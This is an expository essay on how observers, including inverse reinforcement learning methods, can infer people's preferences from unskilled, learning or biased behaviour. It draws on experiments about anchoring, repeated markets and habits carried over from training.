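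They first simulated people steering across maps with roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The simulated people differed in how much they cared about each rule and how well they steered. When the observer assumed a badly wrong skill level, such as by treating a novice as an expert, the values it inferred for positions on the map were about 100 times as far off as when it estimated skill and preferences together. Five journeys were usually enough to tell whether someone had low, medium or high skill, but working out their preferences took about fifteen. The observer chose from a list of candidate combinations of skill and preferences. When the true combination was missing from the list, the error in the inferred values was about six times as large as when it was included.

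To test on real users, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues used recordings from an earlier study. Eight people had marked preferred roads and restricted areas on the floor plan of a simulated warehouse, then each steered a robot across it once. Six of the recordings were usable. Three drivers had estimated coefficients of about 3.3 to 3.6, and the other three about 1.0 to 1.15. Two of these weaker drivers took the longest routes, at 168 and 176 steps, and often went the wrong way along roads they had marked themselves. The researchers inferred that both cared most about arriving quickly but lacked the skill to do so.

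The third weak driver is harder to interpret. This driver took 132 steps and went the wrong way along a road 15 times, while a driver whom the researchers rated as skilled took 130 steps and also went the wrong way 15 times. The third driver's route could have come from either a skilled driver who didn't care about using the preferred roads or an unskilled driver who didn't care about avoiding the restricted areas.

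Nobody had recorded what the drivers wanted, so Carreno-Medrano and colleagues could not check the inferred preferences directly. Instead, they calculated the route that a near-perfect driver with each person's inferred preferences would take. These routes were shorter than the drivers' own, at 110 to 132 steps, and most broke fewer of the person's own rules. This is weak evidence that the inferred preferences were right, because near-perfect steering would improve the route under almost any preferences that gave some weight to distance. The simulations are good evidence that assuming the wrong skill level harms the inference, but six journeys cannot show that the method recovers real people's values.

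A model with a single level of skill may also be too simple. A traveller who can read the prices on a menu but not the ingredients may choose carefully on price while paying no attention to spice. An observer who uses one β for everything would conclude that she doesn't mind spicy food. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes a separate coefficient for each feature of the options. The robot asks for a second set of demonstrations in which the person attends to the features that the first set left unclear. It then infers the person's goals using a high coefficient for those features in the second set and a low one for the rest. In an unfamiliar restaurant, an observer could similarly ask the traveller to choose again with spice in mind, and give little weight to what her second order suggests about price.

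### What behaviour alone cannot settle

The confused button-presser and the third weak driver are examples of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function *R*, which is what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, biases and false beliefs. They assume that the observer already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so he only has to split this behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

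Any reward function can explain a person's behaviour if it is paired with the right planner, meaning the rule that turns her reward function into behaviour. The proof takes one line, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the person wants. If an observer acts on her behalf without assuming anything about her planner, there is always some reward function she might have under which his policy falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

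It is natural to reply that he should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. Consider the traveller who always orders an omelette. These three explanations all fit, and each is hardly more complicated than a plain description of what she does:

- She wants nothing, and simply orders omelettes.
- Her only aim is to do exactly what she does, and she succeeds every time.
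- Her only aim is to avoid doing what she does, and she fails every time.

The observer can also reverse both halves of any sensible explanation, so that she wants the opposite of what he thought and is exactly as bad at getting it as he thought she was good. The reversed explanation is longer by little more than two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and their proof covers any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly.

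They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones. It has to include facts about how people go wrong, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer who looks for the simplest explanation may therefore choose a silly one.

Their example of a reversed goal comes from poker. Alice holds a strong hand, which only four tens could beat, and Bob is playing very confidently. She must call or fold, and she calls. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have the tens, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. An observer who could see her reasoning might tell them apart by checking whether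 she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's hand would also help in practice, but only because the observer assumes that she would then act sensibly.

Bernheim's quarrelling family had the same difficulty, since they agreed about how people choose but disagreed about what was good for them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what counts as a mistake or which goals are likely. The observer can't get these assumptions from behaviour. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they presumably share many of them.

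Despite the theorem, an observer can still hope to infer what people want. If he assumes that a woman mostly gets what she is after in her own kitchen, he will usually be right, and the assumption rules out all the silly explanations. The assumption is harder to defend in an unfamiliar kitchen, and he can't check it by watching her there for longer.

### Finding out what a person wrongly believes

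One way to get the missing information is to watch people act when their goal is already known. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses this method to infer people's false beliefs about how a task works. If an experimenter asks someone to move a counter left and she presses the button that moves it down, her choice suggests that she thinks that button means "left". Once he has inferred her beliefs, he can use them to interpret her actions when he doesn't know her goal.

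Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users on a grid of 49 squares. They scrambled the buttons, so that the one a user thought meant "left" might move the user down. The users acted almost perfectly given what they believed the buttons did. A standard IRL method, which assumed that they understood the buttons, inferred the wrong goals. When the researchers first estimated the users' beliefs from tasks with known goals, the same method inferred the goals accurately. Estimating beliefs and goals together, without any tasks whose goals were known, worked better than guessing but much less accurately than estimating the beliefs first.

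A single task with a known goal isn't enough to show what a person thinks each button does. If she is only ever trying to reach the top corner, the observer can explain any press by supposing that she thinks every button leads there. She has to pursue several different goals before the observer can rule this out.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, they still crashed often. They seemed to underestimate gravity, and their moves would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. Reddy and colleagues used this slower version as an estimate of how players believed the game worked. A computer used that estimate to infer where each player was trying to go, then fired whichever thruster would actually take the craft there. With this help, players landed successfully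 much more often and crashed much less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

Everyone in this experiment was trying to land between the flags, so the experiment shows that the researchers had a useful model of the players' mistakes, but doesn't test whether they could infer an unknown goal. It also doesn't prove that the players' beliefs were false. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know how something works but find it too demanding to plan with that knowledge, so they plan with a simpler version. A player who thinks gravity is weak and a player who can't react fast enough to real gravity may press the same buttons. The difference hardly matters if the aim is only to help them land, but it matters more when deciding whether explaining the physics would be enough or the players need practice.

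The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same while the observer estimates them. Reddy and colleagues think this is reasonable for people who have had some practice and still find the controls awkward. It is less reasonable for someone on her first day, whose beliefs may change with every attempt.

### Learning from someone who is still learning

A person's changing behaviour can give an observer information that an expert's behaviour would not. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, show how with the example of a machine that has two buttons. One usually gives an apple and sometimes a banana, and the other does the reverse. The observer wants to know which fruit a person likes.

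Suppose the fruit she likes is worth half a unit to her, the other is worth minus half a unit, and her β is 2. If she already knows how the machine works, how much the observer learns from her choice of button depends on how reliable the buttons are. If each gives the wrong fruit one time in ten, a press of the apple button multiplies the odds that she likes apples by about 5. If each gives the wrong fruit four times in ten, the factor is only 1.5, because it hardly matters to her which one she presses. If each gives the wrong fruit five times in ten, the buttons are equivalent and the observer learns nothing from her choice.

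A newcomer who knows nothing about the machine presses a button at random, so her first press is no evidence of what she likes. Suppose an apple comes out. If she likes apples, she will probably press the same button again, and if she doesn't, she will probably try the other. If she values the first button as much as the fruit it gave her, her second press changes the odds that she likes apples by a factor of 2.7, however unreliable the buttons are, because she is reacting to the fruit she got. When the buttons give the wrong fruit four times in ten, this one press is stronger evidence than two presses by the expert, which together change the odds by a factor of at most 2.2.

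To learn this, the observer has to know that she is new to the machine and see both which button she pressed and what came out. A tourist board with only the receipts from a visitor's first two dinners would know what she switched from, but not whether the first dinner had disappointed her or she was guessing again.

Giles and Chan then simulated a larger task, on a five-by-five grid with a hole and two squares that gave rewards. Each reward could be any whole number from 0 to 4, so there were 25 possible reward functions. Moves sometimes went sideways by accident. The observer could learn more from someone who was still learning the task than from someone who already knew it when β was 2, but the reverse was true when β was 10. In small, randomly generated environments, each demonstration by a learner was less informative than one by an expert, but a series of demonstrations by a learner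 taught the observer more than a series by an expert. An expert keeps giving evidence about the best route, while a learner reacts to many different outcomes, including some that an expert would avoid.

All this depends on the observer recognising that the person is still learning. When the simulated observer watched a learner with a β of 2 but assumed she already knew the task, it gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations, and guessing among the 25 candidates would give 4%. The early demonstrations were the most misleading. The observer did about as badly when it treated an expert as a learner.

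The observer did not have to know exactly how the person learned. Giles and Chan used a family of learning rules on a scale from 0 to 1. When the person's rule was at 0.5, the observer gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% if he assumed any rule between 0 and 0.8. Allowing for learning at all mattered more than getting the details of the learning rule right. The results also support the common practice of letting people rehearse before a researcher records their choices, at least if the researcher plans to treat them as experts.

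These findings should make researchers slower to discard people's early choices. But every learner in the study was simulated and followed one of a few standard learning algorithms. Giles and Chan say that researchers still need to test whether people learn in a similar way. A person who sees an apple come out might press the other button just to find out what it does, and an observer who expected her to repeat whatever she liked would draw the wrong conclusion.

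Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can be sure of without knowing the person's learning rule. They assume only that she gets better in the long run. Let her regret be the total value she has lost by not taking the best action every time. After *T* choices,

regret = T × R(best action) − [R(a₁) + … + R(a_T)],

where R gives the value of each action, on a scale from 0 to 1. She counts as a no-regret learner if her average regret per choice falls towards zero as she makes more choices. She can make any mistakes she likes at the beginning, so long as they become rare or trivial.

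An observer can learn the best action of such a person by always predicting that it is the one she took last. His first prediction is a guess, which adds at most 1 to his loss. After that he makes exactly her mistakes, one step later, so his total loss is at most her regret plus 1, and his average loss also falls towards zero. If a traveller loses 10 units over 100 dinners, an observer who keeps recommending whatever she had the night before will lose at most 11. The same method works when her situation changes between choices, provided the observer remembers what she last did in each situation.

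But he can't learn how much better the best action is. Suppose she orders an omelette every night, and nothing on the menu is better for her. She might love omelettes and get nothing from the other dishes, or she might like everything equally. Either way, she has no regret and he sees only omelettes. However long he watches, any guess he makes about the strength of her preferences will be wrong by a fixed amount in one of these cases. To learn how she ranks the other dishes, he needs her to choose them sometimes.

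The traveller who settled on omelettes without tasting the tripe is not a no-regret learner. If she kept ordering omelettes whenever tripe was available, she would lose the same amount each time, and her average regret would never fall to zero. An observer who copied her last choice would keep recommending omelettes. The result applies only to people who keep exploring until they find the best option or one almost as good.

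Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for a learner who follows the Boltzmann rule and whose estimates of how good the options are become accurate over time. She keeps making mistakes at a rate that depends on how bad they are, so the observer can infer how much better one option is than another from how often she chooses each. If her β is 1 and she orders the omelette 60% of the time, the stew 30% and the tripe 10%, then the omelette is better than the stew by ln(60/30), or about 0.7 units, and the stew is better than the tripe by ln(30/10), or about 1.1. Her early orders distort these percentages, but less and less as she makes more choices. The observer has to know β, and she must have tried every option at least once. The guarantee is also weaker if she rarely chooses one of them.

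Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open two conjectures about this second kind of learner. Under both, an observer could predict how often she will choose each option, with a total error that grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of choices. The conjectures differ in whether she faces the same options every time or her situation changes. Proving either would also guarantee that the observer could identify her best action. They add that the Boltzmann rule is not a realistic account of limited human thinking, because someone would have to estimate every value perfectly to make mistakes at exactly the rate the rule predicts.

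### Combining several people and several settings

An observer who can't find an expert may still have several novices with different weaknesses, and could fit a separate β for each. But methods that find the goals that make the observed behaviour most probable tend to give high value to whatever people do often. If most novices make the same detour, the observer may mistake it for a goal.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, suggest inferring people's goals from limits on how badly each person does. Suppose an observer knows that one traveller's dinners fall short of the best available by at most 1 unit on average, and another's by at most 3. The observer can reject any account of their shared tastes that implies an average shortfall of 2 units for the first traveller or 4 for the second. Observing more people may rule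 out more accounts, but it cannot restore a rejected one.

Kim and colleagues prove that the observer can sometimes narrow the possibilities down to goals that make the best behaviour optimal, even though nobody he has watched comes close to that behaviour. The people he watches must together cover enough of the possible actions, and some of the limits must be tight, because a limit that is too generous rules out very little. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which their method recovers the right set of goals while two standard methods, one based on the Boltzmann rule and one based on ranking people from better to worse, stay wrong by a fixed amount.

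However, the observer needs some basis for setting the limits. If he thinks a novice loses at most 1 unit when she really loses 3, he may reject her true tastes. In a setting that is new to everyone he watches, he may have no way of knowing how badly they are doing. The method also assumes that everyone has the same goals, which is more plausible for people steering a robot to a given spot than for people ordering dinner.

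Watching one person in several settings avoids that last problem, and it may be necessary for predicting what she would choose somewhere new. Behaviour in one environment usually fits several reward functions, which can imply different choices in another environment. The traveller's habit of choosing full restaurants at home, for example, fits both a taste for crowds and a taste for good cooking. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on earlier proofs that as few as two environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity, if actions lead to sufficiently different outcomes in each.

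They also propose a way to choose which environment to observe next. The observer first watches the person in every available environment to roughly estimate her goals. After that, he always picks the environment that would reveal the most about the remaining uncertainties that would affect her behaviour. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to infer goals that carried over equally well.

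Villin and colleagues assume that the person is an expert in every environment, with a known level of consistency. When that is false, their guarantees still hold, but with an extra error proportional to how far she falls short. This is a serious limitation for studying people in unfamiliar settings. The most informative environment for an observer is one where things that normally occur together no longer do, and a person who has relied on the usual pattern may not have noticed the change. For example, a city where the full restaurants are no better than the empty ones is ideal for finding out whether a traveller likes crowds or good cooking, but only after she has learned that crowds there are no guide to the food.

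## Experiments that give people practice

Laboratory experiments can easily test whether practice makes choices more reliable, because an experimenter can have someone make the same kind of choice ten or twenty times in half an hour. Choices usually change with repetition, but it is harder to tell whether they are moving closer to what people value or only becoming more consistent with each other.

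Suppose the traveller's hotel auctions its dinners, and she bids €4 for a tripe dinner that would be worth €9 to her. She may be starting low because she thinks the auction works like haggling, or she may understand the auction but expect to dislike tripe. In Braga and Starmer's terms, she needs institutional learning in the first case and value learning in the second. If her bids rise over the week, an observer can't tell from them which kind of learning has taken place. An experimenter can, by designing a task that leaves only one kind of thing to learn.

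### When the experimenter knows the right answer

One way to do this is to sell people tokens and promise to buy each one back for €6. Economists call the €6 an induced value. People already know what €6 is worth to them, so if someone names a different price for a token, the mistake must come from the procedure. According to *Preference Discovery*, Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux found in 2004 that people can converge on the true induced value when they repeat the task. They compared the random-price procedure from the earlier apple example with an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

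Some arithmetic suggests why people might need the repetition. Suppose the random price is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €10, and the buyer pays that price whenever it is no higher than the one she named. If she names *b* for a token worth €6, her average loss, compared with naming €6, is

(6 − b)² / 20.

Naming €4 costs her an average of 20 cents a round, when the most she could expect to make is €1.80. Naming €5 costs her only 5 cents. If she names €4, she misses a bargain only when the random price falls between €4 and €6, which happens in one round out of five. She could easily play several rounds without any sign of her mistake.

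Experiments with induced values can show that practice removes confusion about a procedure, but not that it teaches people what they want, since the experimenter has already told participants what the tokens are worth.

In the experiment in *Preference Discovery*, 646 online players could learn something closer to tastes, the values of invented fruits. Each player had 10 or 20 rounds to spend a small budget on the fruits or on bread, which was always worth 65 points a unit, and the points were worth real money. Players started with a rough guess at each fruit's value, and the software replaced the guess with the true value once they bought a unit of that fruit.

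In the first round, about 42% of players chose what would earn them the most if their current beliefs were right. By the last round, 65% of those with 10 rounds and 69% of those with 20 did so. Some of the other choices were probably experiments, or reflected caution about untried fruit. But in 21% of all choices, players took a fruit they had tried when they knew another available one was worth more, which neither curiosity nor caution explains. Most of these errors were small, with players losing fewer than ten points a unit in 64% of them. The abstract of an earlier version of *Preference Discovery* reports that people learned as predicted, but "with even more error than our theory suggests".

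The players' choices settled before they had finished learning. Among those with 20 rounds, 75% tried nothing new in the last five, yet only 58% had tried every fruit that was better than bread. About a third had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had still missed one that was better. Players whose final choices fitted their own beliefs did no better than the others, earning 95.0% of the points they could have earned, compared with 95.1%.

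These losses look small partly because the fruits differed little in value. No fruit was worth more than 80 points, so someone who bought only bread would have earned at least 81% of the possible total. People who settle too early on a job or a house could lose much more.

This experiment isolates value learning by giving every player fixed tastes and a computer that reports them exactly. It is good evidence about how far people explore when they have tastes to discover, but its design assumes that people have such tastes for real goods and does not test whether they do.

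### Repetition with and without feedback

Gambles are a harder case because nobody assigns people the right answer. Many people treat a small chance as larger than it is. Someone who treats a 5% chance of €100 as a 12% chance might pay up to €12 for a ticket that returns €5 on average. Economists describe this with a weighting function *w*(*p*), the weight a person gives to a probability *p*. The function is linear when *w*(*p*) = *p*, so that a 5% chance gets a weight of 5%.

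In an experiment with 62 participants, people's weighting became more linear if they saw the result of each gamble straight after choosing, as Plott's hypothesis predicts. It did not become more linear among participants who made repeated choices without seeing the result after each one. *Preference Discovery* cites a similar result by van de Kuilen and Wakker on the Allais paradox, in which people's preference between two gambles reverses when the experimenter changes a part that both gambles share. Repetition reduced these reversals only when people got feedback.

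So experimenters shouldn't expect people to discover anything just by answering the same question many times. It is less clear what the participants who got feedback learned. They may have learned how they feel about risk, or they may have started to ignore rare events because they hadn't seen them happen. Someone who faces a 5% chance ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it come up. Ignoring it would also make her weighting more linear at first, without teaching her anything about her tastes. Experimenters could test this by running more rounds and checking whether people start to give rare events too little weight.

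Linear weighting is also an economist's standard of good choice, which a person may not share. If she buys lottery tickets because she enjoys spending the week hoping to win, paying a high price for a small chance could accurately reflect her values.

### Prices for an unpleasant noise

The best-known evidence against Plott's hypothesis comes from an experiment in which people put a price on listening to a horrible noise. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), chose a noise because it has no market price to remember and people don't get used to it much. Everyone heard a sample first, so they knew what they were pricing but were unfamiliar with the task of pricing it.

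In the main experiment, 132 people, most of them students, heard a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. The experimenters asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and asked the rest nothing. Each person then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, three times each. A randomly drawn price determined whether they heard the noise and were paid.

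People who had first considered 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents. Those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40, and those who had considered no figure asked for 44. The gap did not shrink significantly over the nine rounds. Yet within each group the prices looked sensible. Across all the groups, the average price rose from 28 cents for 10 seconds to 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute.

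Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than a specific price. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine, and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. She could say yes or no to paying $25 for the ordinary bottle. If she says yes, she will also agree to pay $25 for the rare one, and she'll put a higher price on it than on the ordinary one. Her answers will be in the right order even if her first answer was nearly random.

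A second noise experiment, with higher stakes and sounds ten times as long, shows how much the first answer matters. People asked for $5.16 to listen to 600 seconds of noise if they priced that length first, and $7.15 if they had already priced 100 and 300 seconds. For 100 seconds, they asked for $3.78 if they priced it first and $2.01 if they priced it last. Both groups seem to have started from a vague idea of a few dollars and then adjusted up or down for length.

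An observer could safely conclude that any one of these people dislikes long noises more than short ones. But it would be a mistake to treat that person's price as a measure of how much they dislike the noise, and use it to decide whether soundproofing their flat was worth the money.

People may have known how bad the noise was without knowing what that was worth in money, but this can't fully explain the results. In the second experiment, the first figure people considered came from their social security numbers. Those with high numbers asked for more money than those with low numbers, but they didn't rank the noise any worse relative to other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds. This suggests they had trouble translating dislike into dollars, which would be less damaging to the idea of stable tastes. But Ariely and colleagues found a similar effect without money when they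 asked 59 people to choose between the noise and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes.

*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, goes further, reporting three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it.

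The nine rounds gave people little useful feedback, so it isn't surprising that the effect of the anchor, as psychologists call the first figure, persisted. Someone who asks for 60 cents when the random price is 45 doesn't hear the noise or earn anything, and she doesn't find out that she would have been happy to listen for 45. People who had considered the higher figure heard the noise 2.8 times on average, compared with 4.5 times for those who had considered the lower one. They had more reason to lower their prices but got less practice at listening. They also earned less, $1.53 against $2.16. Players of the fruit game had the same problem with fruits they wrongly expected to be bad.

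People also price familiar goods arbitrarily. In another of the experiments, business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers and then bid for chocolates, wine, a book and computer accessories. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But more than 95% of students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. If the effects are really this large, familiarity with a kind of product doesn't guarantee that a person knows what it is worth to her.

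### Attempts to repeat the result

The size of that effect is disputed. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the main noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna, using the same recording. People who had considered 10 cents asked for 19.6 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 25.2. This 29% difference was a little over half the original 50%, and was not statistically significant. Both averages counted every answer above a euro as 101 cents, as the original researchers had done with answers above a dollar. Without that adjustment, the averages were almost identical.

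The behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson argued in a 2013 reply on their blog, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that the Bologna results were too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a large one. Almost half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down. They also compared the effect of the anchor with the effect of the noise's length, and found the ratio similar in both experiments. The figures in Maniadis and colleagues support this. Lengthening the noise from 10 seconds to 60 raised prices by 134% in the original and 84% in Bologna, and in both experiments the anchor's effect was a little over a third as large. The Bologna students may have cared less about the noise, or wanted less money for it.

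The original data for this experiment are lost, so nobody can settle the matter by rechecking them. Maniadis and colleagues accept that anchors probably affect prices and doubt only that the effects are as large as first reported. They also calculate that if one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, and a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true one, a single statistically significant result is only 64% likely to be right. Simonsohn and colleagues respond that the original article reported five strong, statistically significant results, and that selective reporting is unlikely to have produced them.

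Evidence from ordinary products is also mixed. Simonsohn repeats the social security experiment with his students every year, as a survey with no real purchases, and presents it as a successful replication. He and his colleagues also report that Yoon, Fong and Dimoka reproduced the result with real decisions. But when other experimenters asked a large group of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine for an obviously random price, the price had no detectable effect on how much they valued the wine. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes earlier studies of anchoring on preferences as inconsistent, unlike the robust effects in classic anchoring tasks.

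The largest review points to a possible reason. The preprint *50 Years of Anchoring* combines 2,603 measured effects and finds that a high anchor raises answers by about 0.8 standard deviations relative to a low one. But the published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports weaker effects, or none, when the anchor is a random number or people have money at stake. The social security experiments had both. It seems that irrelevant figures can change people's prices, but usually by less than the original experiments suggest.

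The claim that practice doesn't weaken the anchor is less well supported. It rests mainly on the original experiments, and Maniadis and colleagues found some signs in Bologna that repetition had an effect.

### The shaping hypothesis

Plott expected markets to be especially good at bringing out people's preferences, because people lose out when they make mistakes in them. Someone who bids €9 for a dinner that is worth €6 to her may win it for €8 and regret it. Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, call this market discipline. But people mostly learn from it when their valuations are close to the price. If the price is €7, someone who values the dinner at €20 will pay €7 whether she bids €20 or €12, so she won't learn that €12 was too low.

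People tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Experimenters often use this gap to test market discipline, and it tends to shrink in repeated markets. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, set out two explanations. People might be learning to act on preferences they already had, or their preferences might be adjusting to the prices they see, which is the shaping hypothesis.

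Suppose the traveller would pay €4 for a dinner voucher but, if she already owned it, would sell it only for €10. The market price is €7, and after each round she moves both figures halfway towards it. The gap between them falls from €6 to €3, then to €1.50, and after four rounds it is less than 40 cents. If the market price had been €12, her figures would have become just as consistent, but both would have ended up near €12. Their consistency therefore doesn't show that the voucher had been worth €7 to her all along.

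To tell the explanations apart, experimenters therefore need to change the price without changing the goods or the people. If practice brings out existing values, people should end up with the same valuations whichever price they see. Isoni and colleagues manipulated the prices that people expected, and also looked at markets whose prices had drifted apart. Both the expected prices and the differences between market prices affected what people said the goods were worth, which is hard to explain by market discipline alone.

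Ariely and colleagues had found something similar when they auctioned the noise to groups of six to eight students. The three lowest bidders had to listen, and each was paid the fourth-lowest bid. The average bid for a minute of noise was 67 cents in groups that had first considered 10 cents and $2.11 in groups that had first considered a dollar. Over nine rounds, bids within each group drew closer together, but the two sets of groups did not. A researcher who had seen only one group would have seen its bids converge, with no way of knowing that other groups were converging on a different price.

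Later work suggests that prices are only part of what changes people's bids. *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2010) confirmed that the gap between buying and selling prices shrinks in repeated markets, but found that preference reversals between choosing and pricing bets did not fade in the same way. If markets brought out consistent preferences in general, both should have disappeared.

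*Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* reports two experiments in which a moderate amount of market experience removed the usual reversals, but more experience produced the opposite reversal. The shaping hypothesis predicts that people move their bids towards past prices. There was little sign of this, and much stronger evidence that people cut their bids after a bad result.

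Cutting bids after losses could produce this sequence. Of Lichtenstein and Slovic's two casino bets, one loses ten times in twelve and the other only once. Suppose a gambler starts by pricing the risky bet at 12 chips and the safe one at 9, plays both every round, and lowers her price for a bet by one chip whenever it loses. On average, the two prices meet after four rounds, at about 8.7 chips. After eight rounds, she prices the risky bet at 5.3 and the safe one at 8.3, even if she would still choose the risky one. An experimenter who stopped after four or five rounds might report that experience had stopped her from overpricing the risky bet, when she would have gone on to underprice it.

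### How much consistency should count

Seeing someone become consistent with practice can be weak evidence that practice has brought out her values. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that it has and that she is only following her first answer or the market price. If 90% of people become consistent in the first case and 80% in the second, her consistency multiplies the odds that practice has brought out her values by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability from 50% to 53%. Watching her repeat herself for another month would add almost nothing, because she would be expected to do so in either case.

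He would learn more by comparing people who started from different anchors or saw different prices. Suppose such groups have a 90% chance of agreeing in the end if practice brings out their values, but only 20% if it doesn't. Agreement would then multiply the odds by 4.5 and make him 82% sure. The groups did not end up agreeing in the noise auctions or in the markets that Isoni and colleagues studied.

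Even when people agree, they can be wrong about options they have all avoided. After 20 rounds of the fruit game, players undervalued the fruits they had never tried by an average of 15 points, because they had mainly corrected guesses that were too high. Two groups of travellers who had both avoided tripe could wrongly agree that it wasn't worth €4, and nobody would find out unless someone got them to eat it.

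## Experiments on habits carried into a new environment

An observer who sees a traveller only abroad can't tell whether she likes crowded restaurants or is following a rule from home. In a laboratory, an experimenter can control both the familiar environment and the new one. He trains people in an environment where one rule works well, moves them to one where another rule works better, and sees which rule they follow. If he also randomly assigns people to different kinds of training, the groups should start with the same values on average, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the training.

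Such a difference doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Training might change what people want or remind them of a principle they already hold, so the rule they carry over may express a value.

### Learning which rule to use

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people choose between rules of thumb according to how well each has paid off so far. They called the theory strategy selection learning. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, sets it out as an algorithm:

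1. The person has an expectancy *q* for each rule, a positive number for how much she expects from it. Her first expectancies come from similar situations in the past.
2. She picks a rule with a probability equal to its share of the total, so the chance of picking rule *i* is qᵢ / (q₁ + … + q_N).
3. She applies the rule, with an occasional slip, and receives a payoff.
4. She adds the payoff to the expectancy of the rule she used and leaves the others alone.

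Suppose the traveller has two rules for choosing a restaurant: follow the crowd, or pick the shorter menu. A good dinner is worth one point and a bad one zero. After years at home, she has an expectancy of 90 for the crowd and 10 for the menu, so she follows the crowd nine nights in ten. Abroad, following the crowd gets her a good dinner half the time, while picking the shorter menu gets her one three-quarters of the time.

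If every night brought exactly the average result, she would still be following the crowd 89% of the time after a month. She would need about 24,000 dinners, or 66 years, to become equally likely to use either rule. She seldom tries the shorter menu, so she seldom finds out that it works better. Following the crowd started with a large lead, and it keeps earning points because half of those dinners are good.

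Nobody learns that slowly, and small changes to the theory make her learn much faster. If a bad dinner took away a point instead of adding nothing, she would need about 560 dinners. Rieskamp also considers a version with forgetting, in which every expectancy shrinks by a fixed proportion before each update. With a rate of 7%, the average he estimated in one experiment, she would need only about 100 dinners even if bad ones took away no points. In all these versions, her behavior in her first weeks abroad is mainly evidence of what used to work at home.

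People bring habits into the laboratory too. Rieskamp reanalysed a 2003 experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, in which 24 people repeatedly chose which of two companies' shares would do better. They earned 7 pence for each right answer and could buy up to six clues at a penny each. Guessing without buying any clues would earn 3.5 pence a round on average, whereas buying all six left at most a penny. Yet Rieskamp estimated that 14 of the 24 initially favoured adding up all the clues over take-the-best, a strategy that stops at the first clue that separates the options. By the end of 180 rounds, take-the-best predicted people's choices better than adding up all the clues did.

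An observer who saw only the early rounds might have concluded that these people cared more about information than about money. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) suggests that people feel safe when they use all the available information and have to learn that they can ignore some of it. In another of the 2003 experiments, 38% of participants kept paying for a worthless clue. That was a mistake if they wanted only money, but some people may gladly pay a penny to feel that they have done a job properly.

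### Routines that no longer pay

Bröder and Schiffer (2006) asked 120 people to choose among three companies' shares 160 times. Each piece of information a participant looked at reduced her eventual gain by 4%. In one market, take-the-best earned more because extra information cost more than it was worth, while in the other, weighing several clues earned more. After 80 choices, half of the participants moved to the other market, and half of those who moved got a hint that something had changed.

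Rieskamp later classified each participant by the rule that best fitted her choices. These are the proportions who followed the better-paying rule in the second half:

| Second market | Had been there from the start | Had just moved there |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best pays more | 77% | 65% |
| Weighing the clues pays more | 70% | 27% |

In the second row, both groups faced the same market and payoffs, and differed only in their first 80 choices. An observer who saw only the second half might have thought that most of the newcomers disliked paying for information, when they had come from a market where doing so was a waste of money.

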